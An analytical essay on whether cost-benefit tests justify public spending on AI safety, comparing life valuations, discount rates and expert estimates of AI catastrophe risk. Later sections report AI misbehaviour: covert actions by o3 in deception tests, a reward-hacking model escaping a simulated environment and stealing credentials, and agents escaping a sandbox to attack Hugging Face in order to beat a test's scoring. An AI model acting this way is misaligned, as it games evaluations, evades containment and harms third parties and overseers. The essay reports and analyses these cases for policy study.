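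Money people save is also worthless to them if the catastrophe kills them. Economists call this the "dead anyway" effect. Someone with a 20% chance of dying has only an 80% chance of enjoying her savings, so she should pay about 25% more for each unit of safety. At a 1% risk, she should pay about 1% more.

Those two considerations raise the value of protection, while the worry about adding up VSLs lowers it. Martin and Pindyck respond to that worry by trying a VSL of only 2 or 3 times lifetime consumption. For an American who consumes $56,000 a year and has 40 years left, that is about $4.5 million to $6.7 million. Shulman and Thornley's $7 million is just above this range. Their package would still narrowly pass at $4.5 million if everyone alive in 2035 counts, but if only Americans alive today count, the break-even value rises to about $5.4 million and the package would fail at the bottom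 of the range.

### Why governments can't appraise catastrophes one at a time

Cost-benefit analysis normally judges each project separately. That works for a bridge, because paying for it leaves the country about as rich as before. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that judging projects separately can fail when they are large.

In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. With an η of 2 and no discounting, people would give up 33% of their consumption, now and at the future date, to prevent one catastrophe if it were the only threat. If the other threatens too, they would give up 40% to prevent the first, because they expect to be poorer and each remaining pound matters more. They would give up 60% to prevent both, less than the 80% they would give up if the two amounts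 simply added together.

Suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Judged separately, each project is worthwhile, since 40% is more than 35%. But once society has chosen to prevent one, preventing the other is worth only a third of remaining consumption, which is less than the 35% it costs. Society does best by preventing one and accepting the other. Martin and Pindyck also construct a case with three catastrophes in which society does best by preventing two and accepting the third, even though preventing the third has by far the highest benefit relative to its cost.

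Their estimates for pandemics suggest that real threats could be large enough for this to matter. They assume that a pandemic arrives about every 50 years and kills 4% of the population on average, a death rate similar to that of the 1918 influenza. Americans should then be willing to give up about 10% of consumption every year to remove the threat. The figure for severe economic slumps is about 23%, and the figure for removing both threats must be less than 31%. Without the threat of slumps, the pandemic figure would be about two-fifths lower. If pandemics are twice as frequent and slumps more damaging overall, it rises from 10% to 18%.

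A government that added the 8% average from Jones's simulations to these sums, and then added separate estimates for climate change and nuclear terrorism, would soon overcommit the country. The amounts have to be calculated together, and Jones estimates the amount for AI alone. Shulman and Thornley's package is small enough to avoid the problem. It costs about $40 billion a year, or 0.13% of GDP, so paying for it barely changes the value of the next project. Martin and Pindyck warn, though, that many small projects can cause the same problem as a few big ones.

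### Counting years of life instead of lives

Health economists often value years of life rather than lives, using the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year in full health. Shulman and Thornley apply this method to their package as a check. They estimate that a catastrophe that killed every American about ten years from now would destroy about 14.6 billion years of life. Multiplying that by 5/9 for the share of people killed, by the 0.1 percentage-point cut in risk and by $100,000 per QALY gives $810 billion. Discounting that over ten years at 7% gives $412 billion.

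At $100,000 per QALY, the package's benefit is $412 billion, only 3% more than its $400 billion cost. At $50,000 per QALY, a figure that American researchers often cite, the benefit is $206 billion, well below the cost. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 threshold has no particular moral basis and dates from the mid-1990s, and that adjusting it for inflation and growth gives more than $100,000. This is fair, but it doesn't address who receives the benefit, since the $412 billion includes benefits to children born over the next decade. If 80% of the life-years belong to Americans alive today, as in their main calculation, the benefit to those people is about $330 billion, which is less than the cost even at $100,000 per QALY.

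The 14.6 billion years come to about 44 for each of 330 million Americans. Shulman and Thornley discount all 44 as if they arrived at once in ten years' time, although the last of them would arrive more than 50 years from now. An analyst who discounts year by year would discount the later years more. The table shows the effect. Only the $412 billion figure is Shulman and Thornley's, and the others are rough estimates that adapt their formula by giving every survivor exactly 44 more years.

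| Discounting | 0.1 pp cut, $100,000 per QALY | 0.5 pp cut, $100,000 per QALY | 0.5 pp cut, $50,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% until the catastrophe, none within a life | $412 billion | $2,060 billion | $1,030 billion |
| 7% throughout | $127 billion | $634 billion | $317 billion |
| 3% throughout | $332 billion | $1,660 billion | $831 billion |
| 1.5% throughout (the traditional British rate for health) | $508 billion | $2,540 billion | $1,270 billion |

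With a 0.1 pp cut in risk, the discount rate now decides the result. The package fails at 7% and at 3%, and passes at 1.5%. The highest figure for discounting throughout is four times the lowest, because the benefit stretches over half a century even though the catastrophe is only ten years away. So the climate economists' dispute can return inside the lifetimes of people already alive. With the 0.5 pp cut that Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the package passes at every rate if a QALY is worth $100,000. (Real ages vary, and allowing for that would lower the figures for discounting throughout by roughly a tenth at 3% or 7%.)

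The value of a statistical life (VSL) needs no further discounting for later years, because the wages workers demand for dangerous jobs already reflect how they value those years. It would be a mistake to divide a VSL of $7 million by 44 years, get $159,000 a year, and then discount those years. An analyst who discounts at 3% should instead divide by 24, the discounted equivalent of 44 years, which gives about $289,000 a year. Discounting and adding up those yearly values then returns the original $7 million.

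The benefit falls only when the price of a year of life comes from another source, such as a medical threshold, and stays fixed while discounting reduces the value of future years. Governments could also let the price of a healthy year rise with incomes, as Freeman and Groom recommend for Britain, which would offset some of the discounting. The 7% row therefore applies the method harshly. The 3% row is harder to dismiss, but whether the benefit covers the cost there depends partly on rounding. Shulman and Thornley's measures add up to $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion, so a benefit of $332 billion would just cover the unrounded cost.

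The AI programme has a much wider margin than the package. On the harshest assumptions used here, $50,000 per QALY and a 7% discount rate throughout, $10 billion of AI research breaks even if it cuts the risk of catastrophe over the decade by about 0.016 percentage points. That is ten times the cut required with a $7 million VSL, but only 1.5% of the risk that Ord's estimate implies for the decade.

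### Which method would a government use?

An American agency would normally use the VSL. HHS's *Updating Value per Statistical Life Estimates* (2021) makes it the main approach to valuing deaths and reserves a constant value per QALY for an additional check when a regulation mostly affects the very young or the very old. A global catastrophe would kill people of every age, so the check would be optional. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, which is in force again, lets agencies choose their VSL but tells them not to vary it by age, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. The circular also suggests that agencies consider reporting a value per year of life alongside the VSL. Under this guidance, an agency would report the $646 billion as its main result, with the QALY figures beside it.

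A health ministry that buys medicines would start from the QALY instead. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises on treatments for the health service, has recommended a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. Shulman and Thornley think that range has the same defects as the American threshold of $50,000. But if AI safety competed with cancer drugs for the same budget, a minister would have good reason to apply the same threshold to both.

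A different difficulty is that an agency may decline to put a price on the benefit at all. In January 2026, the U.S. EPA stopped giving a dollar value to certain health effects of ozone and fine particles, according to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026). Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that the agency said its earlier method conveyed too much certainty and that it would stop assigning these values while it considered alternatives. The agency will still estimate how much pollution its rules prevent.

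The EPA has not abandoned the VSL in general, and it can still regulate air pollution because the Clean Air Act requires it to set standards without weighing industry's costs against the money value of better health. No such law requires research on AI safety. An official who thinks the benefits of cleaner air are too uncertain to price is unlikely to accept a price for preventing an event that has never happened. That reluctance is a bigger obstacle to the present-generation case than the choice between $7 million and $14 million.

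Agencies that want higher values have met resistance too. In February, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on the VSL and returned to a method in line with other agencies, partly because the guidance appeared to inflate benefits to reach a desired result. Anyone who proposed a special, higher VSL for AI catastrophes would face the same complaint, even with good arguments about lost heirs.

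### Harms that are not deaths

Shulman and Thornley's figures count only deaths, but survivors of a global catastrophe would also suffer. Martin and Pindyck's model assumes that survivors stay as rich as before, but its way of converting deaths into lost consumption allows a rough estimate of the survivors' losses. The estimate here uses an η of 2 and a VSL of 7 times lifetime consumption. If five people in nine die and the other four permanently lose half their consumption, the survivors' losses add about 11% to the harm from the deaths. If the survivors lose three-quarters of their consumption, their losses add about 34%.

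Loss of control over AI is harder to value. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or the "permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The question combined the two outcomes, so the answer doesn't show how much of the 5% involves anyone dying.

The QALY can work a little better here than the VSL because it measures the quality of a year as well as its length. Suppose a takeover killed nobody but made every remaining year of life 10% worse. Using Shulman and Thornley's method and $100,000 per QALY, cutting the chance of such a takeover by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $74 billion to Americans. A $10 billion research programme would break even if it cut the chance by about 0.013 percentage points, so it could pass the test even if AI never killed anyone.

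The 10% is only an illustration. QALY weights come from people's views of illness, pain and disability, so a healthy, well-fed population that had lost all say over its future might score close to the maximum. Some people would consider that life barely worse than their present one, since they have little say over government now, while others would consider it worse than death. Surveyors could ask what share of income people would give up to keep humans in charge, as they already do for small risks of death. If the average answer were 20% of consumption for life, Martin and Pindyck's conversion would treat a takeover that killed no one as about as bad as a disaster that killed 3.6% of the population, or roughly 12 million Americans.

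## How likely catastrophe is and what spending can achieve

The values American agencies assign to a life differ by a factor of about two, and over ten years the choice of official discount rate changes the result by even less. Estimates of the danger from AI differ far more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The present-generation case avoids the dispute over Stern's discount rate, but it relies on probabilities that people dispute even more.

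### Who gave the estimates, and to which question

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes how the group randomly varied the wording of many questions among respondents to see whether it changed their answers.

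AI Impacts asked survey respondents for the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, both with and without a limit of 100 years. But when the question named people's inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10%. These medians can't all be correct probabilities, because every catastrophe with that cause is also a catastrophe from AI advances.

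Newspaper headlines reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. They left out disempowerment, which the survey question also covered. The distinction matters for a cost-benefit test that counts only deaths.

AI Impacts published the next round of its survey in September 2026 but had collected the answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that the group invited 19,874 researchers, that about 10% responded, and that 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%.

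The doubling of the median overstates how much opinion changed. Respondents favour round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. In 2023, between 38% and 51% gave such answers, depending on the question, and in the later survey 51% did. The average answer to the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that any tendency of worried people to answer more often did not distort the 2023 result much. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, respondents were paid, and about 95% of those who started finished. Among people who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, the median was still 5%. These facts are good evidence against such a bias, but they don't prove that the 85% who never replied think the same. The later sample may also be biased toward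 less worried researchers, since those at the leading AI companies publish less in those venues and are probably underrepresented.

A self-selected audience answered very differently. Before a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk, attendees' average answer to a slightly altered version of the same question was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

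In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and had them exchange arguments over several months. The experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, and the discussion did little to narrow the gap. Superforecasters earn their title mainly by predicting geopolitical events accurately, as the institute explains in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Those questions usually have an answer within a few years. Nobody knows how well the skill carries over to an event that has never happened, and superforecasters have lately underestimated AI progress.

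| Who answered | When | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no time limit | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | The same, within 100 years | median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | The same, no time limit | median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | median 3% |
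| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | median 0.38% |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives no single probability. It says that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control permanently but are improving in relevant ways, and that experts disagree widely about how likely such a loss of control is.

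Vaguer survey questions produce numbers that are hard to use. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a panel of 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes. If the 24 risks were independent and "catastrophic" meant billions of deaths, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be above 70%. The experts presumably had much smaller disasters in mind. In a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. This result can't be converted into a probability of disaster, because "very plausible" has no set numerical value and the poll asked only about risk.

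Individual insiders have given more exact estimates, though not on better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that he considers the risk from today's models low. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said in the same interview that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", which suggests that his figure deserves little weight.

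### Turning a survey answer into a yearly budget

The cost-benefit test requires the chance that billions of people will die within a particular decade, but the researchers estimated the chance of death or disempowerment at any time. Converting one to the other requires assumptions. The assumptions here, which are only for illustration, are that half of the bad outcomes involve mass death and that the danger is constant over a century.

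The blogger Richard Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less in December 2024, and a quarter answered 25% or more. The table converts these figures, and the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100, into a risk per decade. It also shows how much of that risk Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion AI programme would have to remove to break even on their cautious inputs.

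| Starting estimate | Chance of mass death per decade | Share the programme must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile of researchers, 1% | 0.05% | 3.1% |
| Median researcher, 10% | 0.51% | 0.3% |
| Upper quartile of researchers, 25% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Median superforecaster, 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | 3.2% |

Both the relatively sceptical researchers and the superforecasters could support the programme if they thought it would remove about a thirtieth of a small risk. They would have much less reason to support the amounts of spending in Jones's model, where the best amount falls to zero if the risk is 0.1%, even before any correction for the model's time units.

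Jones's simulations show how heavily such models depend on the assumed risk. When Jones raised the maximum risk from 2% to 10%, average optimal spending rose from 8.1% of GDP to 20.7%. His error about time units inflates both figures, but the effect of the change is still clear. Raising his discount rate from 1% to 7% changed optimal spending far less.

Hanania draws a different lesson from the quartiles. People can usually trust experts who agree, he argues, but these experts don't agree on anything. He's right about that, and an official who wants to combine their views has to choose a method. Suppose she trusts two experts equally, one of whom says 10% and the other one in a million. The ordinary average is 5%, so the much lower estimate only halves the higher one. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two figures and takes the square root, is about 0.03%. Some forecasters prefer this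 method because it gives very low estimates more influence. The two averages differ by a factor of about 160.

The ordinary average of the probability estimates is the natural choice for calculating expected costs and benefits, because a 50% chance that a high estimate is right should count for half of that estimate. But one confident pessimist can then outweigh many sceptics, which is a good reason to ask how the pessimist reached that estimate.

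### The sceptics' case

No AI system has caused a disaster on anything like this scale, so forecasts of one rely on chains of reasoning about machines that don't yet exist, without the kind of historical record available for road crashes or pandemics.

Some sceptics go further and argue that those chains are weak. Richards and two other Montreal academics wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, in response to a 2023 statement by prominent experts who wanted the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. The four accept that superintelligence is possible and ask what it would have to do to wipe people out.

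Their central point is that AI depends on people to mine metals, build chip factories, run power stations and lay cables. A superintelligent system would presumably know this and try to keep these people alive. It could do without them only if machines ran the whole chain from raw material to finished computer, and robotics has advanced far more slowly than software. Every large step towards such an economy would take years and be visible to everyone, so people would have many chances to intervene. Likewise, an AI could control weapons of mass destruction only if governments handed them over.

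They also doubt that intelligence is what drives species extinct. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and helped wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of which were presumably more intelligent than plants.

This is a serious argument against the scenario in which an AI decides that humanity is in its way, but it is weaker against others. An AI that causes a disaster by mistake hasn't considered whether it needs electricians, and neither has a person who uses AI to design a pathogen. Richards and colleagues themselves accept that misuse of ordinary AI could cause massive numbers of deaths. Their plant example also fits the argument poorly, since the species died even though the plants had no plan. Shulman and Thornley's test counts deaths from AI regardless of what the machine intended.

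An AI that depended on human workers might prefer controlling them to killing them. This is a reason to shift some probability from extinction to disempowerment. The usual value of a statistical life doesn't measure the harm of disempowerment, because it covers only the risk of death.

Attention is also limited. Richards and colleagues argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year and academics can study only so many problems, so making extinction a global priority would push aside surveillance, biased decisions, job losses and authoritarian states' use of AI. Rules aimed at a runaway superintelligence could also do harm. For example, limits on releasing AI models openly might make the industry less transparent and protect monopolies.

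Many researchers share these priorities. In the December 2024 survey, 83% thought AI that spreads false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals, Portfolio reports. In a separate study of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still worry more, day to day, about forged videos.

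The attention argument is strongest against making AI extinction one of society's highest priorities, as signatories of the 2023 statement asked. It is weaker against spending $1 billion a year on research. Richards and colleagues say such research should continue, and they expect some of it, such as work on detecting manipulation, to be useful soon. They give no evidence that spending on one kind of AI risk has reduced spending on another, and the same project can often address both.

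### How small a probability is enough

Supporters of the programme argue that their case doesn't depend on the 10% estimate. If spending $10 billion pays for itself by cutting the risk by 1 in 65,000, a person can believe the experts' estimate is ten times too high and still support the spending.

Richards and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that eternal damnation is so terrible that it is rational to believe in God however unlikely it is that He exists. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero is enough to justify belief. The comparison has some force against a longtermist who counts 10^16 future lives, but it doesn't fit the present-generation case, where the loss is finite. Valued at $7 million each, all the lives in America are worth about $2,300 trillion. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, a programme that cut the risk by one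 in a billion would be worth about $650,000, so nearly every programme with so small a chance of helping would fail the test.

Richards and colleagues cite asteroids as an existential risk that society sensibly gives low priority. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet this century at about one in a million. The same calculation would justify spending around $65 million over a decade to remove that danger completely, a result consistent with the low priority. Richards and colleagues accept, as Shulman and Thornley do, that the size of a risk matters, but the two groups disagree about the size of the AI risk.

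The answer fails for smaller probabilities. Nobody can tell by reflection whether a research programme cuts a risk by 1 in 65,000 or by 1 in 650,000, yet it would break even in the first case and return only $1 for every $10 spent in the second. Surveys don't help at this scale, because people who answer in fives and tens aren't measuring differences of a thousandth of a percentage point. AI Impacts itself discusses the concern that some people who say 5% mean something far smaller. Ordinary people's estimates are even less reliable, since the trained group in Coleman and colleagues' experiment gave a median less than half that of the untrained group.

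A government that accepted unverifiable claims of this size would also have trouble refusing the next one. Funding a hundred campaigns, each with a frightening story and a claimed risk reduction of 1 in 65,000, would cost $1 trillion. Since every campaign claims the same reduction, officials need some other reason to fund AI safety and turn down the rest. That reason has to be evidence for this danger in particular, such as a mechanism they can examine and early results that could have shown otherwise.

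A reasonable threshold for funding the programme is between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe per decade. At the lower figure, the programme would have to remove 15% of the risk to justify its cost, which is more than anyone has good grounds to promise.

### What safety money has bought

Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate that the package would cut risk by 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine many possible worlds. This exercise only organises a judgement. A reader could imagine the same worlds and estimate 0.01 percentage points without making any identifiable mistake, and the $400 billion package would then return only $65 billion. Jones's result is just as sensitive, because his optimal spending falls to zero if money removes only a fifth as much risk as he assumes.

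There is some evidence that particular safety techniques help. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters that screen users' questions and its model's answers to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In a large set of automated attempts to get round the model's restrictions, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Later that year OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained models to reason about rules against covert behaviour before acting. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers warned that the trained models were also more often aware of being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

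Research can cut measured failures by a factor of twenty or thirty. Whether it cuts the risk of catastrophe by a similar factor depends on how many failures a catastrophe takes. If 1,200 agents each have a 13% chance of misbehaving, at least one almost certainly will. If training lowers each agent's chance to 0.4%, the probability that at least one misbehaves is still over 99%. This thirtyfold improvement would provide almost no protection if a single rogue agent could cause a disaster, but nearly complete protection if a disaster needed hundreds of agents to act together and they failed independently. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because real agents copy each other and share the same training.

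Safety spending can also make AI systems more reliable without reducing the total number of failures. A company that halves its systems' failure rate may feel able to give them twice as much work, which leaves the number of failures unchanged. People may still be better off because the systems do more work, but the safety budget was meant to reduce failures.

Research is valuable partly because it shows what goes wrong. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2026 that a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its training rewards then broke out of a simulated test environment, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure, all within the experiment. Developers who know that badly designed rewards can have such effects can fix the rewards. But Financial Express also reports Hubinger's view that researchers have no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence under control and aren't clearly on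 course to find one. His job is to work on this problem, so his pessimism deserves weight, though he may also have an interest in his field being seen as important.

Public funding remains small. Britain's AI Security Institute opened a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025, about a fiftieth of what Shulman and Thornley's proposed programme would spend in one year. Among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024, 72% wanted more or much more safety research. Their answers reflect a belief that the work is worth doing, but give little indication of how much risk a further billion dollars would remove. A comparison of different companies' safety spending with how often their systems cause serious incidents would help most, but nobody appears to have published one.

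### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them so that they could beat it.

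The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) treats the attack as part of what pessimists had long feared, and it does match their fears in several ways. Nobody told the agents to attack a real company. They cooperated in large numbers, and the safeguards at OpenAI, one of the richest AI companies in the world, failed to contain them. OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July, a week after it ended and several days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

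None of this comes close to killing anyone. Human criminals can also break into a company's computers, and an AI system that can do so might be no nearer to making a pathogen or surviving a determined effort to switch it off. The agents were trying to get a better score on a test. Pessimists reply that this is what worries them, because a system pursuing a trivial goal can harm people without hating them. That is a fair reply, and it makes the incident evidence of how AI systems come to do harm, though not of how much harm they can do.

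The episode supports part of the sceptics' case and weakens another part. Richards and colleagues expected there to be checkpoints where people would notice trouble. In this case people did notice, outsiders investigated, and in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke in favour of slowing down. But it was the victim that raised the alarm. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about half, thinks the companies exaggerate their need to coordinate and could stop on their own.

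Suppose, purely as an example, that an incident like this attack is three times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that isn't. Someone who had put the chance of a catastrophe this decade at 1% should raise it to about 2.9%, and someone who had put it at 1 in 100,000 should raise it to 3 in 100,000. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of almost a thousand. The second person could not have justified the programme before the attack, but now could if it removed half the danger.

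### Could evidence settle it?

Nordhaus, Weitzman and Dasgupta accepted that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but disputed how much people today should pay for the benefit of people a century from now. Critics of the case for AI safety instead dispute whether the danger is real, and mostly don't object to protecting living people.

Facts can't completely settle the dispute over discounting, because the choice of a rate of pure time preference is partly ethical. Experts still disagree about it twenty years after the Stern Review. The American government reversed its 2023 cut in official discount rates because a new president wanted it to, not because of any new finding.

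The probability of an AI catastrophe is an empirical question, but waiting is a poor way to answer it, because years without a catastrophe provide little evidence and a catastrophe would provide it too late. Someone who starts out thinking it equally likely that the risk is 10% per decade or 0.01% per decade should still give the higher estimate a 47% chance of being right after ten years without a catastrophe, and a 42% chance after thirty.

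Any useful evidence has to come from signs that appear before a catastrophe. In a project published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute tested how much such signs might narrow the disagreement among 22 people with sharply different views of the risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

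The Hugging Face attack bears on that question but doesn't answer it, because the agents never faced an attempt to shut them down. Other evidence could strengthen or weaken the sceptics' arguments. If machines began to run mines and chip factories without people, the argument that AI depends on humans would lose its force. If techniques like OpenAI's training against covert behaviour kept working as models grew more capable, the people worried about catastrophe should worry a little less. Some of this evidence could arrive within a few years, sooner than economists are likely to agree about pure time preference. But if the fastest forecasts of AI progress are right, decisions about spending will have to be made before it arrives.

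That makes the evidence itself worth paying for. Suppose a government thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the danger is 1% this decade and that the $10 billion programme would remove a hundredth of it, and a 9 in 10 chance that the danger is negligible and the programme worthless. On the cautious inputs, the programme's benefit is about $65 billion in the first case, so its expected benefit is $6.5 billion. That is less than its cost, so the government should turn it down. If $500 million of testing and incident reporting would show which case is true, early enough to act, the government could fund the programme only in the first case. The expected gain, after the cost of the testing and reporting, is about $5 billion. The testing and reporting would just about pay for themselves even if they detected the dangerous case only one time in ten, provided they raised no false alarms.
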